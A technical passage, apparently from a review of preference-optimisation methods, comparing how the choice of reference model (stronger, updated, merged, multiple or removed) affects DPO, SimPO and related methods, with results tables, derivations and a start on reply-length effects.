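When the reference is a frozen copy of the starting model, it holds the policy close to the model that DPO is meant to improve. Liu and colleagues argue that this can limit the result, because the objective penalises every departure from the reference, including those that make replies better. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) share this concern in *Pre-DPO*. They add that a reference identical to the policy gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, so it doesn't help identify which pairs should count more.

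Lowering beta loosens the reference model's constraint on the trained model, but models start to break down if beta is too low. Another reference therefore has to give better results than using the starting model as the reference at that model's best beta.

### What changes when the policy and reference differ

Let g be the amount by which a model favours the chosen reply:

g(π) = log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)

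The margin is then β · [g(π) − g(π_ref)], so it no longer has to start at zero, and the pair's weight no longer has to start at one half. The reference can therefore give pairs different weights before the policy has learned anything from them. Suppose that β is 0.1. If the reference favours the chosen reply by 20 more than the starting policy does, the margin starts at −2, the loss at 2.13 and the weight at 0.88, so the pair has a large effect on the policy. If the reference favours the chosen reply by 20 less than the policy does, the margin starts at 2, the loss at 0.13 and the weight at 0.12, so the pair has little effect.

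The optimum changes as well, because the factor exp(r/β) now multiplies a different distribution. When β is very high, this factor is close to 1 and the optimal policy is close to the reference. Training then leaves the policy almost unchanged if the reference is the starting model, but if the reference is a better model, training moves the policy towards that model's relative probabilities for the two replies in each pair. β then determines the relative influence of the labels and the reference on the policy.

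### A stronger model as the reference

Liu and colleagues tested this with the two starting models from their beta sweep, mistral-7b and tulu-2-7b. They replaced the reference with either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (20.55% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2) or Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.40%). The table gives the length-controlled win rates after DPO.

| Beta | mistral-7b, Mistral reference | mistral-7b, Llama reference | tulu-2-7b, Mistral reference | tulu-2-7b, Llama reference |
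|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.74% | 13.29% | 7.61% | 9.79% |
| 1.0 | 20.25% | 9.59% | 7.85% | 11.17% |
| 0.1 | 19.58% | 10.99% | degenerate text | 10.31% |
| 0.01 | 17.18% | 15.37% | degenerate text | 9.16% |
| 0.005 | 15.34% | 11.70% | degenerate text | 3.29% |
| Best with itself as reference | 16.25% | 16.25% | 10.46% | 10.46% |

Using Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference raised mistral-7b's best score by four points. Four of the five beta values beat the best result obtained with the starting model as reference, so the useful range of beta was much wider. But the trained model still scored slightly below its reference, which is the same size. A developer who has Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 could use it directly or start DPO from it. The experiment shows that a policy can improve by using another model as its reference, but not that it can outperform that model.

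A stronger reference model did not always give better results. The Llama reference was much stronger than the Mistral one, yet mistral-7b did worse with it than with a copy of itself as the reference. For tulu-2-7b, the Llama reference gave a gain of 0.7 points, which could be noise, and with the Mistral reference the model scored below the 8.50% it had before DPO.

In both successful pairings the best beta was 1.0, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 when the models served as their own references. At beta 1.0, the labels shift the optimal log-odds only a hundredth as much as they do at 0.01. The policy therefore probably learns mostly from the reference, which makes DPO resemble distillation, the training of one model to imitate another.

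Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must resemble the policy. They note that mistral-7b and its better reference come from the same base model, and that tulu-2-7b comes from Llama 2, the predecessor of Llama 3. They did not test this explanation. KL divergence could measure similarity, but it is hard to estimate because there are so many possible replies. The Llama pairing is also a loose match, since the two models divide text into tokens differently. DPO can still combine them because its loss needs only the total log-probability of each reply. Liu and colleagues used only four pairings, with references that differ tenfold in size, so their results cannot separate the effect of similarity from other causes.

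### Updating the reference during training

A developer without a suitable stronger model can let the reference follow the policy. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, propose two ways of doing so in a method called TR-DPO. TR stands for trust region, a term for optimisation methods that allow only a limited move from the latest position. The soft update mixes the parameters of the two models after every training step:

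θ_ref ← α · θ + (1 − α) · θ_ref

Here θ is the policy's parameters, θ_ref is the reference's, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy every τ steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a combined update that mixes the parameters only once every set number of steps.

The reason for updating the reference comes from the gradient of the DPO loss. As a pair's margin grows, its weight in the gradient approaches zero, and so does the curvature of the loss, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. DPO often makes both replies in a pair less likely, which leaves more probability for text outside the dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that the flattened loss makes this drop hard to reverse. A hard update, which replaces the reference with the current policy, returns every margin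 to zero and every weight to one half, and the policy is no longer penalised for how far it has already moved.

They trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on prompts from UltraFeedback. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3-Base was trained on the dataset's existing pairs. Llama-3-Instruct generated its own replies, which a separate model ranked. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate on Arena-Hard, which also uses GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

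| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 15.9% | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| TR-DPO, soft (α = 0.8) | 27.3% | 21.3% | 43.5% | 34.7% |
| TR-DPO, hard (τ = 32) | 27.7% | 20.2% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The gain of nine points for the Base model is large, and it grew steadily as α rose from 0.1 to 0.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its exact size is less certain, because Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied, and because the α and τ in the table were the best settings for the Base model on AlpacaEval 2 itself. The improvement was in chat replies as judged by GPT-4. On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tasks, the Base model averaged 71.2 with DPO and 71.1 and 71.3 with the two versions of TR-DPO.

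The settings did not carry over between tasks. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with a reference update every 64 steps lost to plain DPO by 51.0% to 29.6%, but with an update every 1,024 steps it won by 42.8% to 34.6%. Gorbatovski and colleagues then fixed α at 0.6 and τ at 512, and TR-DPO beat DPO in eight of twelve comparisons across two tasks and three model sizes.

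One of the wins is hard to attribute to updating the reference model. The Reddit summarisation data contain 73,396 pairs, so one pass in batches of 128 takes about 573 steps. With an update every 512 steps, the reference changes only once, about 60 steps before the end. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained this way still beat plain DPO by 49.4% to 41.0%, a gap of about twice the sampling error for 500 prompts.

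Training with an updated reference took only 3% to 4% longer than ordinary DPO. But the reference model must stay in memory, because its probabilities keep changing.

### What repeated updates add up to

An idealised case shows how updating the reference relates to lowering beta. Suppose that training reaches the exact optimum before each hard update and that the labels express the same reward r in every round. Let π₀ be the starting model and π_t the policy after round t. Leaving out the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one, and writing ∝ for "proportional to", the first two rounds give

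π₁(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( 2r(x,y)/β )

Each round multiplies in the same factor again, so after T rounds

π_T(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( T · r(x,y)/β ) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / (β/T) )

After T rounds with the same β, the policy is the same as a single round would produce with the first model as reference and a beta of β/T. If the rounds use different betas, their reciprocals add up: 1/β_effective = 1/β₁ + … + 1/β_T.

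In the earlier example of a long reply that labellers prefer 55% of the time, one round at beta 0.5 raises its share from 30% to 39%. Five rounds raise it to 76%, the same as one round at beta 0.1, and ten rounds raise it to 96%. Each round limits its own step but not the total change, so the effect of a slight preference for length in the labels grows with every round, along with the effect of any preference for quality. IPO loses its protection in the same way, because its finite target gaps also add up across rounds.

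At the optimum, moving the reference achieves nothing that lowering beta would not. Both methods reach policies along the same path away from π₀, and any two policies on that path with the same KL divergence from π₀ are identical. Any advantage of moving the reference must come from training that falls short of the optimum or from new data between rounds.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found some evidence of such an advantage. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and TR-DPO at several betas and had GPT-4 score the replies to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. The two methods scored about the same near the SFT model, but further away TR-DPO scored higher at equal KL divergence. When they matched the distance by using beta 0.03 for TR-DPO and 0.01 for DPO, both chosen and rejected replies stayed more probable under TR-DPO, which suggests that less probability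 had shifted to text outside the data. TR-DPO's replies were also generally shorter at comparable distances, except in one low-beta setting that produced repeated words. These results contradict the idea that TR-DPO only lowers beta, but they come from one small model.

Updating the reference too quickly can also destabilise training. With a soft update at α = 0.8, the starting model's share of the reference falls below 1% after three steps. The reference then nearly matches the policy, so the margins stay close to zero and every pair keeps a weight of about one half. Pan and colleagues object that this removes the differences in weight that make a reference useful. The crude 2023 method that ended in endless repetition also weighted all pairs equally. Consistent with this, Gorbatovski and colleagues found training unstable at α = 0.9 and with hard updates fewer than 16 steps apart.

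### A reference from an earlier run

Pre-DPO keeps the reference frozen but obtains it from a first round of training. The developer trains the SFT model on the preference pairs, then uses the result as the reference when training the original SFT model with DPO on the same pairs. Pan and colleagues call this a guiding reference, because it shows what the policy can learn from the data. The second run starts with the highest weights on the pairs for which the first run most widened the gap between chosen and rejected replies, and lower weights on the pairs that the first run failed to learn.

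Liu and colleagues had tried the same procedure in 2024. With the best DPO checkpoint of mistral-7b as reference, a second run from the SFT model reached 16.75% at beta 1.0, compared with 16.24% for the checkpoint itself. Runs with the other four betas scored between 14.80% and 15.20%, so this was weak evidence for the idea.

Pan and colleagues found larger gains on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used both DPO and SimPO for the first run. SimPO has no reference model and scores a reply by its average log-probability per token. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

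| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base, after SFT | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base, after SFT | 24.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 54.6% |

The average gain was 2.5 points, and average reply length changed by at most about 4%. Extra training does not explain the gain on the two Llama models, because two passes of ordinary DPO, which take as much compute as Pre-DPO, reached only 11.0% and 35.2%.

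The rule for adding up rounds again implies little change at the optimum. For the Llama Base model, the best beta was 0.005 in ordinary DPO and 0.05 in the second run of Pre-DPO. Together they give an effective beta of 0.0045, barely lower than 0.005. If Pre-DPO helps, it does so through the weights that pairs receive during training.

Two details weaken the evidence. For both Base models, the best beta in ordinary DPO was the lowest value that Pan and colleagues tried, so an even lower one might have narrowed the gap. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of two random halves of UltraFeedback. With a guiding reference from the same half, the win rate rose from 11.6% to 13.9% on one half, but only from 13.9% to 14.1% on the other. Random halves of one dataset should give similar gains, so a difference of about two points may be ordinary variation between runs.

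*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) accepts that better references often help, but argues that pairs on which the reference favours the rejected reply can still lose their weight too early, which it calls premature satisfaction. Even a reference trained with SimPO favoured the rejected reply on about 45% of pairs. Pan and colleagues regard low weights on such pairs as useful, because pairs that the first run could not learn may be too difficult or may conflict with the rest. Which view is right depends on how many of these pairs are mislabelled and how many are correctly labelled but hard to learn, and neither paper's results separate the two.

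*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the reference model as a source of bad examples. It takes the reply that the reference produces when it always picks the most likely next token, and penalises the policy's probability of writing that reply. The penalty applies only while the policy still gives the rejected reply a higher probability than the chosen one, because ordinary DPO may stop too early on those pairs. The paper reports relative gains in length-controlled win rate of 5.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For a model that scores 40%, a relative gain of 5.3% is about two points, no larger than the variation between the halves of UltraFeedback.

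### Merging checkpoints into one reference

In iterative DPO, the policy writes new replies between rounds, a judge labels them, and the latest policy becomes the next reference. Labelling errors from one round then carry over into the reference for the next. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, therefore build each new reference as a weighted average of the parameters of the whole series of checkpoints. They learn the weights by maximising the probability of chosen replies relative to rejected ones, with an added term that rewards spreading the weight over several checkpoints.

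They ran three rounds on Llama 3.2 3B with Anthropic's helpfulness data and swapped the labels on 10% of the pairs. Ordinary iterative DPO did best in the second round and declined in the third. With merged references, the final policy beat the SFT model in 68.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 nano. Without the spreading term, most of the weight tended to go to one checkpoint, and the win rate was 63.0%. When the term was so strong that the weights became nearly equal, the win rate was 64.8%.

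Merging also keeps the policy closer to the first model. If averaging parameters acts roughly like averaging log-probabilities, all checkpoints have equal weight and the reward stays the same, three rounds with merging multiply the starting distribution by exp(1.83r/β), compared with exp(3r/β) for ordinary updating. At the β of 0.1 that Fu and Xue used, the effective β would be about 0.055 with merging and 0.033 without it. Part of the benefit may therefore come from staying closer to the first model, and an iterative run at a higher β would be the fairer comparison.

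### Several references at once

Another way to combine models is to hold the policy close to several of them. *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a method called MRPO for this purpose. It replaces the single KL penalty with a weighted sum of penalties, one for each of K references, with weights α_k that add up to 1. To obtain a usable loss, MRPO approximates the solution with one combined reference:

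π̃_ref(y|x) = 1 / Σ [ α_k / π_k(y|x) ], for k = 1 to K

This is a weighted harmonic mean, and the smallest probability dominates it. If two references with equal weights give a reply log-probabilities of −300 and −320, the combined value is about −319.3. Cutting the second reference's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raises it only to −317.7. For long replies, the combination therefore follows whichever model gives the reply the lowest probability, almost regardless of the weights. The approximation is also avoidable, because the weighted sum of KL penalties has an exact solution that averages the log-probabilities, which would give −310 with equal weights.

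A simpler alternative, Multi-DPO, computes a separate DPO loss for each reference and adds the losses with the same weights. *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* argues that MRPO is better because it gives a pair more weight when the references agree that the policy ranks it wrongly, and less when they agree that the ranking is correct.

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, tested both methods by training a Qwen2.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters with seven references of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, including the model itself. MRPO's original scheme gives a reference more weight on pairs where its probabilities for the two replies differ most, even if it gives the rejected reply the higher probability. Wu and Echarghaoui added four schemes, such as weighting each reference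 by its ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. They used length-normalised losses throughout and measured how often the trained policy gave the chosen reply the higher average log-probability per token.

Their schemes beat the original on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the original failed numerically within five batches on UltraFeedback. But ordinary DPO with a single reference beat every combination on SafeRLHF for six of the seven references. On UltraFeedback, only Multi-DPO with weights based on held-out accuracy did better on average, and variation between runs could explain the margin. Multi-DPO also matched or beat MRPO under nearly every scheme, contrary to the original argument.

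Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference mainly keeps the text coherent, while the policy learns nearly everything from the preference pairs. They compare using a reference to ridge regression, which keeps estimates stable by pulling them towards zero, although nobody expects the true values to be zero. On this view, looking for a better reference is mostly wasted effort.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since changing the reference moved mistral-7b from 16.25% to 20.25% and made tulu-2-7b produce degenerate text at some betas. The two experiments measured different things. Wu and Echarghaoui trained on only 5,000 pairs and checked how the policy ranked existing replies, not the quality of the text it generated. Ranking accuracy can keep rising while the quality of generated text falls, so their study is evidence against combining references to improve ranking, but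 it doesn't show how the choice of reference affects the replies a policy generates.

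## The case for removing the reference

If the reference does little more than keep the text coherent, as Wu and Echarghaoui concluded, something simpler might replace it. Several methods from 2024 train on preference pairs without a reference model. The best known is SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which Pan and colleagues used for some of their first runs.

### Cost, and the score that guides generation

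One argument for dropping the reference is that a second copy of the model takes up memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the saving at 70 to 140 GB for a model of 70 billion parameters. That is a modest share of the total, because training also stores gradients and optimiser data for the policy. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs. SimPO used about 10% less memory per GPU and about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation. They acknowledge that DPO could match the memory figure if the software ran the reference separately. A frozen reference needs only one pass over the training replies, so saving memory and time is a weak reason to remove it unless the reference keeps changing, as in TR-DPO.

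Meng and colleagues also argue that DPO trains the implicit reward, which depends on the reference, whereas the finished model generates text from its own probabilities alone. They use the average log-probability per token to approximate what guides generation. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly, the rejected reply had the higher average log-probability.

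This mismatch may not be a fault, since even DPO's optimal policy can rank a pair differently from its implicit reward. Models also usually generate text by sampling one token at a time, which does not maximise the average log-probability of the whole reply. The average matters directly in beam search, which keeps several candidate replies and ranks them. Ranking accuracy can rise while text quality falls, so only experiments can show whether removing the mismatch helps.

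### Removing the reference makes it uniform

The simplest way to remove the reference is to delete it from the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β · log π(y⁺|x) − β · log π(y⁻|x) )

Liu and colleagues prove that training with this loss corresponds to maximising

average of r(x,y) + β · H(π), where H(π) = average of −log π(y|x)

H is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly over replies. The proof follows the derivation of DPO, except that the optimal policy is exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), which omits the reference model's probability.

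The entropy bonus is a KL penalty in another form. Suppose there are N possible replies and the reference gives each of them probability 1/N. Then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log N − H(π)

Subtracting β times the policy's KL divergence from a uniform distribution is the same as adding β times the policy's entropy, apart from a constant. Deleting the reference therefore still leaves a penalty, but the penalty now pulls the policy towards a model that assigns the same probability to a good answer and a random string.

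In the earlier example with two possible replies, a uniform reference would give the long one a probability of 50% instead of 30%. The optimal share of long replies would then rise from 39% to 60% at beta 0.5, and from 76% to 88% at beta 0.1.

With real text, the pull towards length is much stronger. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 times as many strings of 301 tokens as of 300, so a uniform distribution over all strings up to some maximum length puts nearly all its probability on strings close to that maximum. The usual reference, an SFT model, has no such effect because it gives almost all of these strings negligible probability.

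Training does not get near this optimum, where the policy would produce mostly gibberish at a high beta. The policy starts as the SFT model and a small learning rate keeps it from moving far, but the loss no longer has a term that pulls it back toward that model.

### A controlled test on mistral-7b

Liu and colleagues compared this loss with DPO on mistral-7b, with the same data and starting model and the best beta for each loss. They also tested a third loss, which scores a reply by how probable it makes the prompt. By Bayes' theorem, this amounts to DPO with a reference that computes the reply's probability without the prompt. They used the SFT model as that reference.

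| Reference in the loss | Best beta | Length-controlled win rate | Ranking accuracy | Mean reply length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 7.57% | 0.435 | 205.0 |
| SFT model (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25% | 0.605 | 359.4 |
| None | 100 | 12.84% | 0.697 | 744.5 |
| SFT model without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63% | 0.602 | 389.3 |

Without a reference, the model still improved on its starting point, but it gained about 40% less than with DPO and wrote replies twice as long. A reference given no prompt kept replies almost as short as DPO did. The log-probability it assigns to a reply cannot depend on whether the reply answers the question, but it still falls with every extra token. This suggests that much of the reference's effect on length comes from that fall, which offsets the same fall in the policy's log-probability.

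Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference-free loss needs a very high beta because greater entropy helps prevent degenerate text. Another possible reason is that a high beta concentrates the loss almost entirely on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. At beta 100, a pair whose log-probabilities differ by only 0.1 in the right direction has a margin of 10 and a weight of 0.00005, while the same difference in the wrong direction gives a weight of almost 1. This would fit the result, in which the reference-free model had the highest ranking accuracy and the lowest win rate of the three trained models.

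The reference-free models also assigned more extreme probabilities to the end-of-sequence token than the DPO models did. But they distinguished less between the ends of chosen and rejected replies, which suggests they had learned less about when to stop.

The test covers one 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as judge. It shows that removing the reference without changing anything else does harm. The published reference-free methods all add something in its place.

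### What CPO, ORPO and SimPO put in its place

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), first used for machine translation, adds a likelihood term on the chosen reply to the loss that Liu and colleagues tested:

L_CPO = −log σ( β · log π(y⁺|x) − β · log π(y⁻|x) ) − λ · log π(y⁺|x)

The coefficient λ sets the weight of the added term, −log π(y⁺|x), which is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Averaged over the dataset, this term equals the KL divergence from the distribution of chosen replies to the policy, plus a constant. CPO therefore keeps the policy close to the distribution of chosen replies instead of to a reference model.

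Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also has a likelihood term. It starts from the exponential of the average log-probability per token, p(y|x), which is a typical token probability for the reply, and compares the odds p/(1 − p) of the two replies:

L_ORPO = −log p(y⁺|x) − λ · log σ( log[ p(y⁺|x) / (1 − p(y⁺|x)) ] − log[ p(y⁻|x) / (1 − p(y⁻|x)) ] )

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the chosen reply has the higher average log-probability, ORPO's odds-ratio term is close to a reference-free loss on those averages, with a beta of 1/(1 − p(y⁻|x)), where p(y⁻|x) is the rejected reply's typical token probability. This beta changes from pair to pair. It is about 1.4 if that probability is 0.3, and 5 if it is 0.8. ORPO thus contained length normalisation before SimPO made it explicit.

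SimPO has no likelihood term. It divides each reply's log-probability by its number of tokens, |y|, and subtracts a target margin γ:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the chosen reply reaches the target margin when its average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than the rejected reply's, which makes its typical token about 1.65 times as probable. β is large partly because it is divided by the reply's length. For a reply of 300 tokens, β/|y| is about 0.007, close to the best values that Liu and colleagues found for DPO on UltraFeedback.

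Nothing in the SimPO loss keeps the policy near the starting model. Meng and colleagues still found that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on chosen replies, stayed reasonably small, which they credit to a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models. Raising beta reduced the divergence for both SimPO and DPO, but less for SimPO. They did not see training collapse in well-tuned runs, but acknowledge that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

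### SimPO's results and ablation

Meng and colleagues trained models from four starting points, using the set-up that Gorbatovski and colleagues later copied. The Base models learned from UltraFeedback's existing pairs, and the Instruct models learned from their own replies, which a separate model ranked. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, except in the last two columns, which give win rates on Arena-Hard.

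| Starting model | Before | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO | DPO, Arena-Hard | SimPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 23.8% | 24.5% | 32.1% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 10.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 28.9% | 28.5% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

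SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. CPO and ORPO, which also use no reference, scored lower than DPO from all four starting points, so removing the reference is not an advantage in itself. A version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained with SimPO reached 72.4%, up from 51.1%, and in September 2024 it ranked first among models under 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena. That run also used a stronger model to label the pairs, so SimPO's loss may account for only part of the gain.

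To find out which part of SimPO matters, Meng and colleagues removed each in turn.

| Loss | Mistral Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |

Without length normalisation, SimPO did worse than DPO and produced long, repetitive text. This version of SimPO uses the same loss that Liu and colleagues tested, plus a target margin. Its result of 11.9% for Mistral Base is close to their 12.84% for a very similar model. Summed log-probabilities therefore did badly without a reference model in two separate experiments.

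This is because a longer chosen reply usually starts with a lower summed log-probability than the rejected one, and the policy has to raise the probability of long text a great deal to reverse the order. On held-out replies, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without length normalisation, 0.59 with DPO and 0.34 with SimPO. DPO's reference thus removes part of the dependence on length. However, DPO's replies were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, so these correlations do not predict how much a model writes.

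The target margin, γ, matters less and works best at a moderate value. As γ increased, SimPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose at first and then fell.

### The target margin as a hidden reference

*RainbowPO*, presented at ICLR 2025, breaks more than ten DPO variants into seven components and tests which ones help. A target margin helped only without a reference model. When Zhao and colleagues added a margin to DPO with a well-chosen beta, the win rate fell steadily as the margin grew.

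They conclude that SimPO's γ is itself a kind of reference. Let a(π) be the chosen reply's average log-probability per token under a model, minus the rejected reply's. Then the quantity inside SimPO's σ is

β · a(π) − γ = β · [ a(π) − γ/β ]

Length-normalised DPO would give this result with an imaginary reference for which a equals γ/β on every pair. Such a reference would favour the chosen reply by the same amount every time, whereas a real SFT model favours some chosen replies and some rejected ones, by varying amounts.

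Zhao and colleagues then mix the two references, using a number α between 0 and 1:

β · a(π) − α · β · a(π_ref) − (1 − α) · γ

The mixture is SimPO at α = 0 and length-normalised DPO at α = 1. An intermediate α did better than either. Some gain is expected from tuning α, since its range includes both methods, but the result still suggests that the SFT model's probabilities contain something useful that a constant margin leaves out. The full RainbowPO method, which combines this mixture with length normalisation and a scaling that varies with the prompt, raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.92% to 51.66% on AlpacaEval 2.

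Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, reach a similar view of the margin. They derive SimPO from the entropy objective, except for length normalisation and γ, which they add as practical changes. (Dividing by length breaks the derivation, because the Z(x) terms cancel only if the same factor multiplies both.) When they trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the reference's preference between the two replies stayed within a narrow range. They infer that a reference used on a fixed dataset may mainly supply a bounded margin, which a constant can replace. But they plotted batch averages, which hide the differences between pairs that the mixed reference would use.

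Their main experiments show where the replacement fails. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts by reinforcement learning, with the policy generating new summaries throughout training. One set of runs used the usual KL penalty, and the other used a length-normalised entropy bonus. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the KL runs were stable, but every entropy run quickly began to over-optimise. With the entropy bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its SFT model, even at a learning rate twenty times lower. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at a tenth of the original rate, but it improved equally well with the bonus set to zero.

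Çağatan and Akgün explain the difference by how each term changes as the policy drifts. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference and pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus grows as the policy's replies become less probable, so it can reward further drift. On a fixed dataset, the policy sees only the replies in the pairs, which may protect SimPO from this drift. Each setting was run only once, and the models are small and old, but the contrast is large. It is a reason to be cautious about dropping the reference when a policy learns from its own new replies.

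### Whether the comparisons are fair

A new method can beat DPO because its developers tuned it better, and ORPO is an example. ORPO's published score on AlpacaEval 2 is 14.7%, while the Zephyr model, trained with DPO at beta 0.1 in a comparable set-up, scores 13.42%. In Liu and colleagues' sweep, DPO also scored below 14.7% at beta 0.1 but reached 16.25% at 0.01.

Liu and colleagues searched for the best beta for DPO but took ORPO's score from the public leaderboard instead of training and tuning ORPO themselves. The 1.6-point gap is also small for a comparison between projects, since Llama 3 8B Instruct without further training scores 26.0% in Meng and colleagues' results and 22.92% in Zhao and colleagues'. The reversal does show that ORPO's original lead depended on DPO's beta being untuned.

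The same explanation does not work as well for SimPO. Meng and colleagues say they tuned every baseline thoroughly and reported its best result, and SimPO's 21.5% for Mistral Base is well above the 16.25% that Liu and colleagues reached by tuning DPO on a similar SFT model. In Pan and colleagues' 2025 runs, SimPO beat DPO when training started from either Base model, though a wider search over DPO's beta might have reduced the lead. SimPO was slightly behind DPO from both Instruct models.

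Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar split on Arena-Hard in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. Starting from the SFT version of Llama 3 8B, SimPO has a win rate of 47.01% and DPO 38.54%. Starting from the Instruct version, the rates are 54.94% and 53.98%. Over three repeated evaluations, the Instruct models averaged 55.86% and 55.32%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals, so that difference could easily be noise. SimPO's lead from the SFT version held up, with averages of 46.03% and 38.31%, and longer replies cannot explain it, since SimPO's were shorter than DPO's.

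Huang and colleagues downloaded the DPO and SimPO models that Meng and colleagues had trained and released in 2024, so these figures are not an independent test of the two methods. They changed only the judge, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o mini, and the settings for generating replies, while the training settings were those chosen in 2024. SimPO's leads of 8.5 and 1.0 points are therefore close to the original 7.5 and 1.2. The confidence intervals cover variation between evaluations of the same model, not between training runs.

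Results on the other benchmarks in the 2026 comparison were mixed. On AlpacaEval, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 9.4 points higher than DPO's when training started from the SFT model and 7.8 points higher when it started from the Instruct model. On MT-Bench, where the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, SimPO scored below DPO from both starting points and lowered the Instruct model's score from 6.78 to 6.51. Huang and colleagues' method, AttentionPO, keeps the reference and gives each token its own weight in the loss. They tuned its beta between 0.001 and 0.02 and settled on 0.005. On AlpacaEval, AttentionPO beat SimPO from the Instruct model, 60.77% to 56.79%, but lost from the SFT model, 21.55% to 32.26%.

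SimPO's advantage is thus clearest when training starts from an SFT model and uses replies that other models wrote. Meng and colleagues suggest that holding a policy close to a weak reference may not help, which would fit this pattern. But the Base and Instruct set-ups differ in the strength of the reference, the source of the replies and the source of the labels, and none of these comparisons changes only one of these.

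## How much longer models write after DPO

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, mistral-7b wrote replies about 75% longer after ordinary DPO, even with the SFT model as its reference. In other studies, the effect of a single round of DPO ranged from doubling reply length to cutting it by about a quarter, and repeated rounds can lengthen replies much further. Longer replies may also be better. The added length counts as length exploitation only if it raises a score without improving the reply, so measuring length alone can't show exploitation.

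### Twice the length of the training data

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) believed their paper, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, was the first to study the problem in DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two sets of human preferences, one covering Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and the other covering summaries of Reddit posts. For each dataset they trained models with beta set to 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05, then sampled 256 replies from each model to prompts outside the training data, cutting off any reply at 512 tokens.

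The labellers had only a slight preference for longer replies, as the lengths in the two datasets show.

| Dataset | Chosen, mean tokens | Rejected, mean tokens | Chosen, median | Rejected, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 79.6 | 75.7 | 57 | 51 |
| Reddit summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 36 | 34 |

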